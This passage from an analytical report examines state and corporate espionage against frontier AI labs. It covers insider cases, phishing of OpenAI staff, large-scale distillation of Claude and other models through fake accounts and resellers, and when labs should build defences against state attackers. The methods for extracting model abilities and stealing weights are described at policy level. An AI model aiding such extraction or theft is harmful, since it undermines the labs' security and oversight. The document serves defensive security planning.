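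The applicants may not have wanted AI secrets, though. North Korea, for example, uses invented identities and front companies to get remote access to technology companies. CrowdStrike says that the country's cyber operations send illicit revenue to its weapons programmes. A North Korean who joins a lab for the salary is part of a state operation, but that operation could have targeted almost any company that pays well. He could still use his access to spy later. Anthropic also warned that states or competitors might pressure genuine employees after they had joined.

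The most direct official claim that a state has recruited AI researchers is about universities, not AI labs. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in September 2026 that a research institution linked to China had paid for academic work on AI and cybersecurity in Britain and secretly passed the results to Chinese intelligence agencies. More than 100 researchers may have helped without knowing it, according to The Korea Daily's *China AI Espionage* (2026). A research grant is less risky than a large hacking operation and costs far less. Academics also often explain their methods to whoever funds them.

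It can be hard to tell whether someone is working for a foreign service, even when governments investigate closely. In November 2026 American intelligence agencies disagreed about whether a Chinese woman who had been close to Jensen Huang was a trained operative or an ordinary citizen the Chinese state had used, according to a newspaper report citing CNN. Huang, who briefly stepped down that month as head of the chip designer Nvidia, disputes that she was a Chinese asset, PBS News reported in December. An AI lab trying to find out whether a friendly investor or a new partner was a spy would have the same difficulty and far fewer resources than a government.

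The labs have responded by hiring people who know how intelligence services work. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic had hired from US intelligence for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. A former FBI agent with nearly 24 years' service has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025, and a former head of the National Security Agency sits on its board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA. Constantin reports that Meta employees outside its Superintelligence Lab can't enter the lab's building, and that even senior vice-presidents need permission to visit.

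According to The Korea Daily's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, leading labs require staff to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards so that cleaners can't copy them. OpenAI's security briefings include stories of Russian attempts to recruit American diplomats through sex. Most of these precautions guard against people already near the secrets, so the labs seem to take human spying at least as seriously as large hacking operations.

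The labs' security measures are better evidence of their beliefs than their public statements, because the measures cost money and annoy employees. The labs may also be acting on information that the public doesn't have, since the White House has promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But a lab would take many of the same precautions against journalists and competitors. Former intelligence officers can also help a company win government business, so hiring them doesn't show how many spies a lab has found.

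### Why public cases are a poor sample

The public is more likely to learn about clumsy attacks than skilful ones. Proofpoint could connect the 2024 emails to earlier campaigns because the group had reused its tools. An intelligence service that wrote new tools to attack OpenAI would not have left that link. OpenAI blocked the emails itself but learned from an outside tip who had sent them. Someone at OpenAI could find the recorder in the conference room because it was a physical object, but an employee who remembers what people say in meetings leaves no such evidence.

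An example with invented numbers shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that over several years hackers make 100 cheap attempts and ten OC4 attempts to steal from labs. Suppose also that the public learns of one in five cheap attempts but only one in 20 OC4 attempts. People would then hear about roughly 20 cheap attempts, and there would be a 60 per cent chance (0.95^10) that they heard of no OC4 attempts. Someone who initially thought ten OC4 attempts and none were equally likely, and then heard of none, should still put the chance of ten at about 37 per cent.

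The lack of public cases is more informative about a very large campaign. If states had made 100 OC4 attempts and the public had a one in 20 chance of learning about each, the chance of hearing about none would be less than 1 per cent. The lack of cases is therefore some reason to doubt that states have attacked labs on that scale, provided that one in 20 is about right. RAND's experts thought such attacks rarely become public, which is consistent with that rate but also with much lower ones.

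A lab that discovers an attack may also keep quiet. OpenAI didn't announce the 2023 break-in, and the public learned about it from a newspaper more than a year later. A lab has little to gain from telling customers, investors and regulators that someone has stolen its secrets. Governments sometimes stay silent too, because a public accusation can reveal how they found out.

Security companies such as CrowdStrike have the opposite incentive, because they sell protection against the attacks they describe. Strider, which sells intelligence about state threats, has the same incentive. Its chief executive said that big technology companies are now targets "in the same way" as countries. These companies see many attacks that nobody else does, and their incentive doesn't make their findings false, but they choose which findings to publish and how to present them. Proofpoint's report on SweetSpecter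 is more credible than most because the company said what it couldn't establish.

Officials can also overstate their case. After Ding's trial, a senior FBI official said that Ding had stolen Google's secrets "on behalf of China's government". Seven months later, the judge ruled that the evidence did not show that Ding had even meant to benefit the government at the time. When the FBI arrested Alfozan, the Director of National Intelligence said the case showed why the United States had to win the "super intelligence race", and praised the president's new Super Intelligence Force. Officials who want money and authority for such programmes benefit when an employee's alleged crime looks like foreign espionage.

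Almost all the public evidence of spying on AI labs comes from American and British companies and officials, who look hardest for spies from China, Russia and North Korea. They have less reason to publicise spying by friendly governments, and no reason to publicise spying by their own. The evidence is therefore a poor guide to which states are most active, and it contains almost nothing about spying on Chinese labs.

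### How much effort the public cases required

Outsiders rarely know what resources an attacker had, so they can only estimate the minimum an operation required. The table below gives rough estimates for the main cases, using RAND's classes. The true class may be higher, because a well-funded service will often try cheap methods first.

| Case | Visible effort | Lowest class that fits | Link to a state |
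|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI forum, 2023 | One hacker, in OpenAI's view | OC1 or OC2 | None known |
| SweetSpecter, 2024 | A few well-aimed emails with reused tools | OC2 | Suspected |
| Ding, 2022 to 2023 | One employee copying files | OC3, because of his access | Not proved in court |
| OpenAI recording device, 2026 | One employee and a hidden recorder, according to prosecutors | OC3, because of his access | Not part of the charge |
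| Chinese attacks on technology companies, 2026 | Many campaigns, some with lasting access | OC3, possibly OC4 | Asserted by CrowdStrike |

None of the four cases involving a particular lab required more than OC3. Two are classed as OC3, but only because they involved insiders, and neither shows evidence of heavy spending. The lasting access that CrowdStrike describes might have taken an OC4 operation, but its reported figures don't identify any AI lab as a victim.

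Anthropic warned in September 2026 that investigators can no longer infer who is behind an operation from its sophistication, because AI has made every stage of hacking easier. A small group with a good model may now produce work that once took a large team, so a lab that discovers a sophisticated attack has less reason than before to conclude that a leading intelligence service was responsible.

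The public cases therefore fall short of OC4 and far short of OC5. They include one probable attempt by a state group, though it took little effort. A group interested enough to email OpenAI's engineers in 2024 seems unlikely to have lost interest after a few blocked emails, especially as the models have become far more valuable since. Leading cyber powers can mount so many OC4 operations that they could have made a more serious attempt without giving a lab exceptional priority. At least one state has quite likely already made an OC4 attempt on a frontier lab, but this is an inference from what such states want and can do, since no public case confirms it.

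The lack of public evidence for OC5 operations against AI labs is very weak evidence of whether any have taken place. States spend much of the money for such operations on avoiding detection. If a state had mounted one against a lab and the public had a 1 per cent chance of learning about it, there would be a 99 per cent chance that the public would still know nothing about it.

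## Whether mass copying of models through public access shows state interest

Few break-ins at AI labs have become public, but Anthropic alone has reported tens of millions of exchanges with its models that it believes Chinese companies used to train competing ones. In this practice, called distillation, a company doesn't need to break in. It opens accounts, often under false names, and records what the model writes. American officials call this theft and think the Chinese government probably knows about it. But the government could know about the copying without ordering or funding it, so the scale of the copying doesn't settle whether a state is trying to steal from the labs.

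### What distillation yields

Unlike a theft of the weights, distillation can't take a whole model, as Toner explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026). Toner leads a security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. A distiller gets a large collection of text, and still needs its own model, engineers and chips to use it. The text lets the distiller shorten or skip some expensive steps.

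*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by the American think tank CNAS, describes four such steps. The distiller can ask the stronger model to write new training examples, clean up existing data, or spell out its reasoning, which many American developers hide to prevent copying. The distiller can also have it grade a weaker model's attempts during reinforcement learning. A simple program can check arithmetic, but judging whether a large piece of software still works after being translated into another programming language takes a very capable model.

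Even strong protection of the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because distillers need only the answers that the lab sells. Stopping them is more like catching fraud, and professional resellers help them. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so companies there buy it from resellers. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. CNAS found a reseller that listed the cost of banned accounts among its ordinary business expenses.

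But a distiller can't query a model that the lab hasn't released, and it will struggle to copy abilities that the lab's safeguards block. These unreleased models and blocked abilities are often what an intelligence service would most want.

### The American accusations

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek's employees had disguised their location to collect ChatGPT's answers, and Google warned of similar attacks on its Gemini models, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24k fake accounts*. Google described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but didn't name those responsible. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detailed account 11 days later, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic also accused Alibaba in June. The table combines Anthropic's two disclosures, using figures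 collected in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think tank report.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main abilities sought |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding, using software tools |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, data analysis, operating a computer |
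| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |

Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and that MiniMax had switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Only Anthropic can count these exchanges, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. It also cites the campaigns in arguing for American limits on chip exports, which it has long supported.

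The totals can mislead about individual companies. CNAS cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges disclosed in February contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, compared with 6.4 billion in the example answers used to train DeepSeek's R1 model. But DeepSeek made only about 1 per cent of those exchanges. If its exchanges were of average length, it took between 1.4 billion and 3.8 billion tokens from Claude. It may have taken much more from other labs, but Anthropic's figures are far stronger evidence against MiniMax and Alibaba than against DeepSeek.

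In a White House memorandum on 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The memorandum named no companies, Defense One (2026) reported. The White House promised to share information with American labs, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable. It imposed no sanctions, though the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

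The most specific official accusation came on 8 September 2026 from the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA, the American agency that helps protect civilian networks. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that since at least late 2024 these companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

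The agencies also said that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy. They inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those features show that the companies found distillation useful, but not how much of their progress came from it. Toner had told the Senate in April that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers kept up with American ones. She pointed to the Chinese developers' own innovation and to other ways they obtained American technology.

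Some details in the advisory are unreliable. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025. This doesn't undermine the general accusation, which several labs made independently, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's exact dates.

### What the companies wanted and what Beijing knew

A software company could sell most of the abilities in the advisory. The agencies said DeepSeek had copied skills in legal work, creative writing, answering questions and acting as a coach or assistant. Moonshot wanted mathematics and software engineering, Alibaba wanted customer service dialogue, image creation and programming, and StepFun wanted coding and the ability to carry out tasks independently. Nothing listed for these companies is specific to weapons or cyberattacks, although a model that programs well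 is usually more useful to hackers too.

This supports the claim that attackers target models for their value before the models become dangerous. The campaigns began in late 2024, months before the labs' first threshold announcement in May 2025. The later campaigns are weaker evidence about timing, because several labs already had models past their thresholds by the time Moonshot was copying Claude Fable 5 in mid-2026. Moonshot could have wanted Fable 5 for its commercial abilities whether or not it was dangerous.

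However, the attackers were companies. Companies look for abilities they can sell, so the list is weak evidence of what an intelligence service would look for. It also doesn't show that the Chinese government was willing to spend anything to get those abilities.

The advisory says the companies acted "Likely with Chinese government awareness" and the industry turned to distillation "Likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Neither phrase means that the government ordered, paid for or organised the campaigns. Awareness is also weak evidence of state interest, because by September 2026 anyone who followed the news knew of the accusations, and the State Department had reportedly complained to Beijing directly. Knowledge in 2024 would be stronger evidence, but the advisory doesn't say when the government found out.

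If a government knows about the copying and does nothing, perhaps because it benefits, that is weak evidence about the interest date. The date depends on how much effort a state is willing to make itself, and tolerating the copying takes very little.

CNAS suggests that the campaigns may have been coordinated, because three companies with different aims used similar methods. But their methods would also look similar if the companies bought access from the same resellers. Shared orders or funding would be much better evidence that the government was involved in the campaigns.

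### Military use of American models' answers

Published Chinese research provides more direct evidence of state interest. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) reviews dozens of papers from 2024 to 2026. In one, members of a Chinese military unit, possibly part of the country's missile force, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to train smaller models that summarise computer code. In another, researchers at Xidian University worked with a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police. They collected eight responses from an OpenAI model to each question, corrected the weaker ones by hand and used the results to improve their own model.

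GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and could not have helped anyone cause a catastrophe. People in a state's armed forces still thought it was worth copying. This is probably the clearest public evidence that military interest in a model can come before the model is dangerous.

But the work took so little effort that a few researchers with an account could have done it. The team also published it openly, which spies wouldn't do. Their project shows that the model was useful to them, but it doesn't show that their government would have paid for an operation to steal it. Cheung notes that such papers appear one to two years after the work, so current projects may be more ambitious.

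The Chinese state can also benefit from distillation without doing any itself. CNAS reports that a military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that runs on DeepSeek's models. If distilling American models made DeepSeek's more capable, the unit has benefited by using a Chinese product. A government that can get useful AI this way has less reason to use spies to get the same abilities.

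### Whether distillation is espionage

The Chinese government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April memorandum's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. In July, when the White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable, the Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries. After the September advisory, a foreign ministry spokeswoman said China had built its AI through its own efforts, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the dispute as a pretext for new American controls on technology.

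Some American companies also defend distillation, though not necessarily the use of fake accounts. In July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter, also signed by Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face, calling distillation an essential technique. The signatories urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary development with taking data without permission. They favoured targeted legal and commercial remedies over broad restrictions, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). These companies have their own interests. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, and the next month Meta released a model it had trained partly by distillation.

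The White House accepts part of this argument. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that Kratsios, while accusing Moonshot in July, said legitimate distillation had a vital role in open innovation. The disagreement is therefore mainly about permission. Anthropic lets customers use Claude's answers, but not to build competing models, and it doesn't let companies in China use Claude at all.

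Breaking such rules is at least a breach of contract, as Toner described it. CNAS argues that using false credentials could also be a crime under American law, either fraud or unauthorised access to a computer. But a specialist in Chinese intellectual property law told Caixin that American companies had turned to lobbying rather than lawsuits because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. A Chinese legal scholar whom Cheung cites considers the labs' rules practically unenforceable. Copyright protects how a work expresses something, not the capabilities that distillation copies.

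Economic espionage would be even harder to prove because, as in the Google case, it depends on what the thief intended or knew. A company that distils a rival's model to sell a better chatbot has an obvious motive that doesn't involve its government. The same technique would be espionage if an intelligence service used it, so the technique alone can't show whether a state is behind the copying.

### Whether distillation leads to theft or replaces it

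Distillation might be an early sign of theft, since companies that badly want a model's abilities could try to steal the weights once a lab cuts off their access. Or it might make theft less attractive by providing a cheap substitute. An example with invented numbers shows that both can be true of the same company.

Suppose a model's weights would be worth $200 million to a company, and an attempt to steal them would cost $60 million, including the risk of sanctions, and succeed half the time. The company would gain an average of $40 million per attempt (0.5 × 200 − 60). But if distillation already provides 60 per cent of the model's value, the weights would add only $80 million, and the company would lose an average of $20 million per attempt (0.5 × 80 − 60). It would therefore have a reason to steal the weights only if the lab blocked distillation.

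With these numbers, theft stops being worthwhile once distillation provides more than 40 per cent of the value. Public access might give an intelligence service that wants a model for hacking only 10 per cent of what it wants, so it would still gain $30 million on average from trying to steal the weights (0.5 × 180 − 60). Distillation may therefore keep companies from stealing weights but do little to deter intelligence services.

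Few companies that want to steal could mount an OC4 operation, although one could bribe an employee. The greater risk is that blocked companies would turn to their government, which might decide that its AI industry needed help badly enough to use its intelligence service. Commercial demand would then lead the state to take an interest earlier.

The evidence is mixed. SweetSpecter emailed OpenAI's staff in May 2024, before the earliest date in the advisory, so suspected state hackers had a reason to target the lab that didn't depend on distillers being blocked. CrowdStrike reported growing Chinese efforts to steal AI technology in June 2026, when distillation was already happening on a huge scale, which suggests that distillation hasn't replaced theft. But in February, Google had seen many attempts to copy models through public access and no direct attacks on them by state groups, which is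 consistent with distillation having replaced theft.

Labs could learn more by comparing what happens when they restrict access at different times. If attempts to steal one lab's weights rise soon after it blocks distillers, while attempts against similar labs don't, demand is probably moving from distillation to theft. But a lab is likely to tighten access just as it releases a more valuable model, which could itself attract more attempts. Labs would also have to share information about attacks, which they usually keep secret.

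An intruder who tries to copy a model already on sale probably wants much the same abilities as a distiller. One who looks for unreleased models or research plans wants things that distillation can't provide, and would probably have broken in even if they could distil the public models. If investigators traced fake accounts and break-ins to the same people or payments, that would suggest that one organisation was choosing between the two methods or using them together.

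Investigators would need evidence of orders, money or shared results to find out whether the Chinese government is involved. Just Security reports that a bill the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in April 2026 would require the American government to document any material help foreign governments gave distillers. Such findings could show much more than the September advisory's statement that Beijing probably knew.

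Knowing how much distillation improves a model would also help. The cleanest experiment would train the same model twice, once with the copied answers and once without, but CNAS estimates that doing this at full scale would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller experiments could give a rough answer. If the gain is small, distillation can't be preventing much theft, and labs could block it without attracting many more thieves. But a lab that blocks distillers should expect more people to try to steal its weights if the gain is large.

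## How early state interest changes a security schedule

SweetSpecter emailed OpenAI's staff a year before any leading lab announced that one of its models might be dangerous. How much a gap like this should change a lab's plans depends on how long its defences take to build and how much harm a theft in the meantime would do.

### How far targeting ran ahead of the thresholds

The length of the gap depends on which event counts as the first sign of interest. The table shows the time between each event and Anthropic's announcement in May 2025.

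| Event | Date | Time before the first threshold announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Google engineer Linwei Ding starts copying files (no proven link to a state) | May 2022 | 3 years |
| A hacker breaks into OpenAI's staff forum (no known link to a state) | Early 2023 | About 2 years |
| SweetSpecter emails OpenAI's staff (suspected link to a state) | May 2024 | 1 year |
| Chinese companies run distillation campaigns (Beijing probably knew, according to American agencies) | Late 2024 or earlier | About 6 months |

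Only the emails were probably a state's own attempt to steal from a lab, so the best public estimate of the gap is one year. That estimate applies only to low-budget attempts, because nobody outside the intelligence services knows when OC4 or OC5 operations against labs began, if they have. The actual gap would be longer if earlier attempts never became public, or if Anthropic's precautionary announcement came before any model was dangerous. It would be shorter if a developer had overlooked the danger of an earlier model.

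The leading labs now have models that they treat as possibly dangerous, so a thief who takes their best model may get a dangerous one. But a lab a year behind them may attract spies before any of its models reaches a danger threshold. The leading labs may again be in that position with automated AI research. The first thresholds they reached concerned weapons and hacking. Fully automated AI research may still lie ahead, and states already have reasons to want the models that lead up to it.

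The first thresholds in labs' frameworks did not require defences against states, so reaching them did not give labs any. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) describes reviews, reported by the Financial Times on 4 December 2026, that rated both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the reviews without access to its internal systems. But in August, Anthropic had called state attackers who use chains of unknown software flaws "out of scope" for its safeguards, and said that no frontier developer was secure enough to stop them.

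The labs could hardly have used their frameworks to prepare in time. If defences against states take two years to build, a lab would have had to start in May 2022 to be ready for SweetSpecter's emails, or in May 2023 to be ready for the first threshold. The frameworks that RAND cites came later, in September 2023 (Anthropic) and December 2023 (OpenAI).

### The rule and a worked example

As before, *I* is the date from which states of a given class are interested, *X* is the danger date and *L* is the lead time. A lab can set its start date in two ways:

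- Danger-based start: *X − L*
- Interest-based start: the earlier of *I* and *X*, minus *L*

The interest-based rule uses the earlier date because a lab can't count on states staying uninterested once it has a dangerous model. If a lab expects to have a dangerous model in year 5 and no serious state spying until year 7, its security should still be ready in year 5, since news of the model could attract spies sooner.

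Suppose a lab expects its first dangerous model in year 5, and expects the most capable states to begin OC5 operations against it in year 3. Its defences against those operations will take three years to build and will reduce the chance of theft from 20 per cent a year to 5 per cent. All these numbers are invented.

| | Danger-based rule | Interest-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| Work starts | Year 2 | Now |
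| Defences are ready | Year 5 | Year 3 |
| Exposure period before the danger date | 2 years | None |
| Chance of theft between years 3 and 5 | 36 per cent (1 − 0.8²) | 9.75 per cent (1 − 0.95²) |

Starting now lowers the chance of theft by 26.25 percentage points. If a theft during those two years would cause $2 billion in harm, starting now is worth up to $525 million (0.2625 × $2 billion).

Because the lab will have to build the defences anyway, it should compare that figure only with the cost of having them two years sooner. If construction costs $400 million and the lab borrows at 5 per cent a year, spending the money two years earlier adds about $41 million in interest. That leaves $484 million, or $242 million a year, to cover the costs of running the defences and of slower research. A large lab could easily lose more than that if the defences seriously slowed its work.

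The value of the early start is sensitive to the chance of theft. If hardening cuts that chance only to 10 per cent a year, the early start is worth $340 million. If the chance is just 5 per cent a year without hardening and 1 per cent with it, the early start is worth about $155 million.

The example also assumes that the lab knows when its models will become dangerous. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that they become dangerous a year early, in year 4. Suppose also that the theft of a dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm. In that year, a lab on the danger-based schedule would face a 20 per cent chance of theft, and a lab that had started early would face a 5 per cent chance. Starting early would save about another $3 billion on average (0.2 × 0.15 × $100 billion), nearly six times what it saves by protecting models that aren't yet dangerous.

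The best reason to be ready early may be that forecasts of danger are unreliable. Someone who cares only about dangerous models can accept this reason and add a safety margin to the danger-based rule. With a two-year margin, the lab in this example would have to start now under either rule.

### If states are already interested

The interest-based rule can give a start date in the past. If top-tier states are interested today and the defences take three years to build, the lab should have started three years ago. If the lab starts now, it will be exposed for three years, with a 48.8 per cent chance of theft (1 − 0.8³). If it waits until year 2, it will be exposed for five years, with a 67.2 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵).

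The comparison slightly overstates the benefit of starting early, because some risk remains after hardening. Over the full five years, a lab that starts now has a 53.8 per cent chance of losing a model, compared with 67.2 per cent for a lab that starts later. Most of the risk comes in the first three years, when neither schedule provides the new defences.

The lab can reduce that risk by finishing sooner or by adopting weaker measures in the meantime. Suppose interim measures immediately cut the yearly chance of theft from 20 to 12 per cent.

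| What the lab does | Chance of theft in the first three years |
|---|---|
| Builds the defences in three years | 48.8 per cent |
| Builds them in two years | 39.2 per cent |
| Builds them in three years and adopts interim measures now | 31.9 per cent |
| Builds them in two years and adopts interim measures now | 26.4 per cent |

In this example, the interim measures help more than finishing a year sooner. They might help much less against an OC5 operation. If they cut the yearly chance only to 18 per cent, the three-year risk would be 44.9 per cent, and finishing a year sooner would help more.

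But most attackers do not run OC5 operations. Researchers from Hacktron, a small security firm in India, broke into OpenAI using Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Interim measures that stop cheap attacks like this one also force states to spend more.

FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a report from the Foundation for American Innovation, lists measures that data-centre operators can start now, before anyone writes a security standard for AI:

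- Protect checkpoints, the copies that a lab saves during training so that it can resume after a failure. Each is also a portable copy of the model.
- Isolate the networks that control the servers, because an attacker who gets into one could spread across a whole cluster.
- Vet the suppliers of firmware, the built-in software that runs hardware.
- Write plans for incidents such as weight theft or tampering with training data.

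### Why the dates are hard to use

Different classes of attacker become interested in a lab at different times, so the lab needs a separate start date for its defenses against each. The next example is also invented, in which AI models become dangerous in year 5.

| Attackers | Interested from | Extra time to build the matching defences | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC3 | Now | 1 year | A year ago |
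| OC4 | Year 1 | 2 years | A year ago |
| OC5 | Year 4 | 3 years | Year 1 |

A lab that started now and worked through the levels one at a time would reach SL3 in year 1, SL4 in year 3 and SL5 in year 6. SL5 would then come two years too late for the OC5 attackers and a year after AI models become dangerous. If the lab began SL5 work in year 1 alongside SL4, it could be ready in time for the OC5 attackers.

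RAND generally recommends having mature versions of one security level's measures before investing in the next, because costs rise steeply. But if an organisation has to reach several levels within a few years, RAND suggests identifying the higher-level measures that take longest to put in place and starting on them in parallel. Work on a slow measure, such as a shielded building, should not distract a lab from basic ones, such as enforcing good passwords.

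The dates when states become interested and models become dangerous also depend on the lab's own progress. If AI doubled the speed of research in the original example, states might become interested in year 1.5 instead of year 3, and models would become dangerous in year 2.5 instead of year 5. Defences that take three years to build would miss both dates even if the lab started today. Scheduling defences around state interest protects a lab against small errors in its forecasts, but not against an acceleration that moves both dates.

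Defences can also change the interest date. A state that would spend $10 million on an easy theft may not spend $100 million on a hard one, so better security may delay serious attempts or send the attackers to another lab. A lab that treats *I* as fixed may underestimate what its defences achieve.

A lab that can't observe a foreign government's intentions can still decide whether to start early by estimating the chance that states will be interested by a certain date. In the original example, an early start was worth $525 million if top-tier states were certain to be interested from year 3. If the chance of that is 50 per cent, and otherwise they will not be interested before year 5, the early start is worth half as much. An early start that costs $200 million is worthwhile if the chance of interest by year 3 is above about 38 per cent (200 / 525).

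### Signs of rising interest

Several signs together could justify changing a lab's security schedule, though no single sign would show that a state had become interested. These are some a lab could watch for.

| Sign | What it suggests | Why it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Well-researched emails reach researchers' personal accounts | Someone has studied the staff | Criminals and rivals send them too |
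| Attackers use previously unknown software flaws | They will use up something scarce to get in | AI makes such flaws easier to find |
| False applicants seek jobs close to weights or research | They want secrets more than a salary | Those may simply be the jobs on offer |
| Strangers follow, befriend or put pressure on staff | An intelligence service is trying to recruit insiders | Most new friends aren't spies |
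| Intruders search for unreleased models or research plans | They want things that distillation can't provide | Competitors want them too |
| Someone opens a decoy file labelled as model weights | An intruder or employee is looking for weights | Curious staff may open it |
| Hackers break into several of the lab's suppliers | They may be preparing a patient, well-funded operation | They may be after the suppliers' other customers |
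| A foreign government makes AI a top intelligence priority | OC5 operations may be close | Officials often announce priorities that they don't fund |

Labs already collect some of this information. Anthropic has told investors about applicants with false identities, and RAND's recommendations for SL3 include decoys. A lab can also watch what happens to similar companies. Constantin mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, which sells data software to governments.

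A lab can learn more from changes over time than from totals. If it doubles its workforce, it will get more false applicants even if no foreign government has changed its plans, so it should track the number of false applicants per thousand applications and which jobs they seek. It should also expect to find more attacks whenever it improves its monitoring.

A visible sign of a state campaign should change a lab's estimate much more than a quiet year. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a state is making OC4 attempts against it. If an attacker then uses an unknown flaw to get into a researcher's phone, and the lab considers this five times as likely with such a campaign under way as without one, it should raise its estimate to about 68 per cent. If instead it sees nothing suspicious for a year, but would notice a campaign only one time in five, it should lower its estimate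 to about 26 per cent.

Labs could learn more from periods when they detect no attacks by sharing what they find. If a state attacked five labs and each had a one in five chance of noticing, there would be a 67 per cent chance that at least one noticed. If none did, a lab that had put the chance of such attacks at 30 per cent could lower its estimate to about 12 per cent. These figures assume that a state interested in one lab would attack all five, and that the labs' chances of noticing are independent.

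*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends that AI companies and governments share information about incidents and near misses. Rosen and Covino propose that the NSA extend its existing industry partnerships to frontier developers to help them detect threats. Governments can also get information that no lab can, such as a foreign agency's orders to its hackers.

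Even reliable signs of state interest would come too late to start the slowest work. By the time a lab notices an OC5 operation, the interest date has passed, so a three-year building project started then would finish more than three years after that date. Signs are more useful for deciding when to switch on measures that the lab has already prepared.

### How long SL5 takes

The most detailed public account of which measures take longest is the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first draft that Thiergart's task force wrote with people from frontier labs and government. It covers only measures that a lab has to plan years ahead, and says that "preserving optionality for SL5 by 2028/2029 requires starting now".

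Building requirements are one reason early state interest changes a security schedule. The standard adapts the rules for rooms where American intelligence staff handle their most sensitive secrets. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier against sound and radio signals, with no windows except where safety codes require them. Equipment can't be wireless, and every entrance needs two sets of interlocking doors.

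The lab has to decide what to protect before it builds, because the standard specifies different construction for protecting only weights and encryption keys than for protecting the lab's methods as well. If states want the methods first, a building designed only for weights will leave the methods underprotected and be expensive to fix.

The lab's choice of site also affects how it can train models. Under the standard, machines that handle the most sensitive weights belong in isolated enclaves, each within a single facility. Hardware limits how much data can leave an enclave, and larger transfers have to travel on encrypted physical media. This may make it impractical to train one model across several distant data centres. IAPS warns that adding security features to a finished data centre costs more than including them from the start, and is sometimes impossible. Companies plan to invest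 hundreds of billions of dollars a year, mostly in AI data centres, so they are making some of these choices now.

Chips take just as much planning. The standard calls for AI chips that keep a model's data encrypted until it is inside the chip and prevent the host computer from reading it there. Chip makers have to add these features before tapeout, when they send a finished design to the factory. The standard notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely partly on the host's processor for this protection, and that commercial chip makers don't plan for physical attacks. It leaves open whether suitable chips will be available in time.

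Software that uses such chips is also at an early stage. The security company Opaque has released an open standard for locking model weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The last slow task is vetting people. The standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Staff at every level fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for American security clearances, and those at the top two levels also have interviews. Only people at the highest level may enter protected areas without an escort, and two of them must always be present. A private company can't investigate people as thoroughly as a government can, so the authors think labs may need government help or new legal powers. Changing the law could take longer than hiring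 the staff.

The task force began in March 2025, so even meeting its target of 2028 or 2029 would take roughly three to four years. But its leader, Thiergart, said in May 2025 that the work needed to happen within one to two years and was probably starting about three years late.

Those dates matter because the standard is mainly for labs close to fully automating AI research. It cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028 and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be only one to two years from building its next generation by itself. If *X* is 2028 and *L* is three years, even the danger-based start date was 2025. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group's description of its work, warns that on the current path SL5 will probably arrive after automated research does.

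On these forecasts, it hardly matters which rule a lab follows for SL5, because the start date has passed under both. The choice still matters to a lab that expects later dates. If it expects state interest in 2030 and automated research in 2035, it would have to start in 2027 under the interest-based rule but could wait until 2032 under the danger-based rule.

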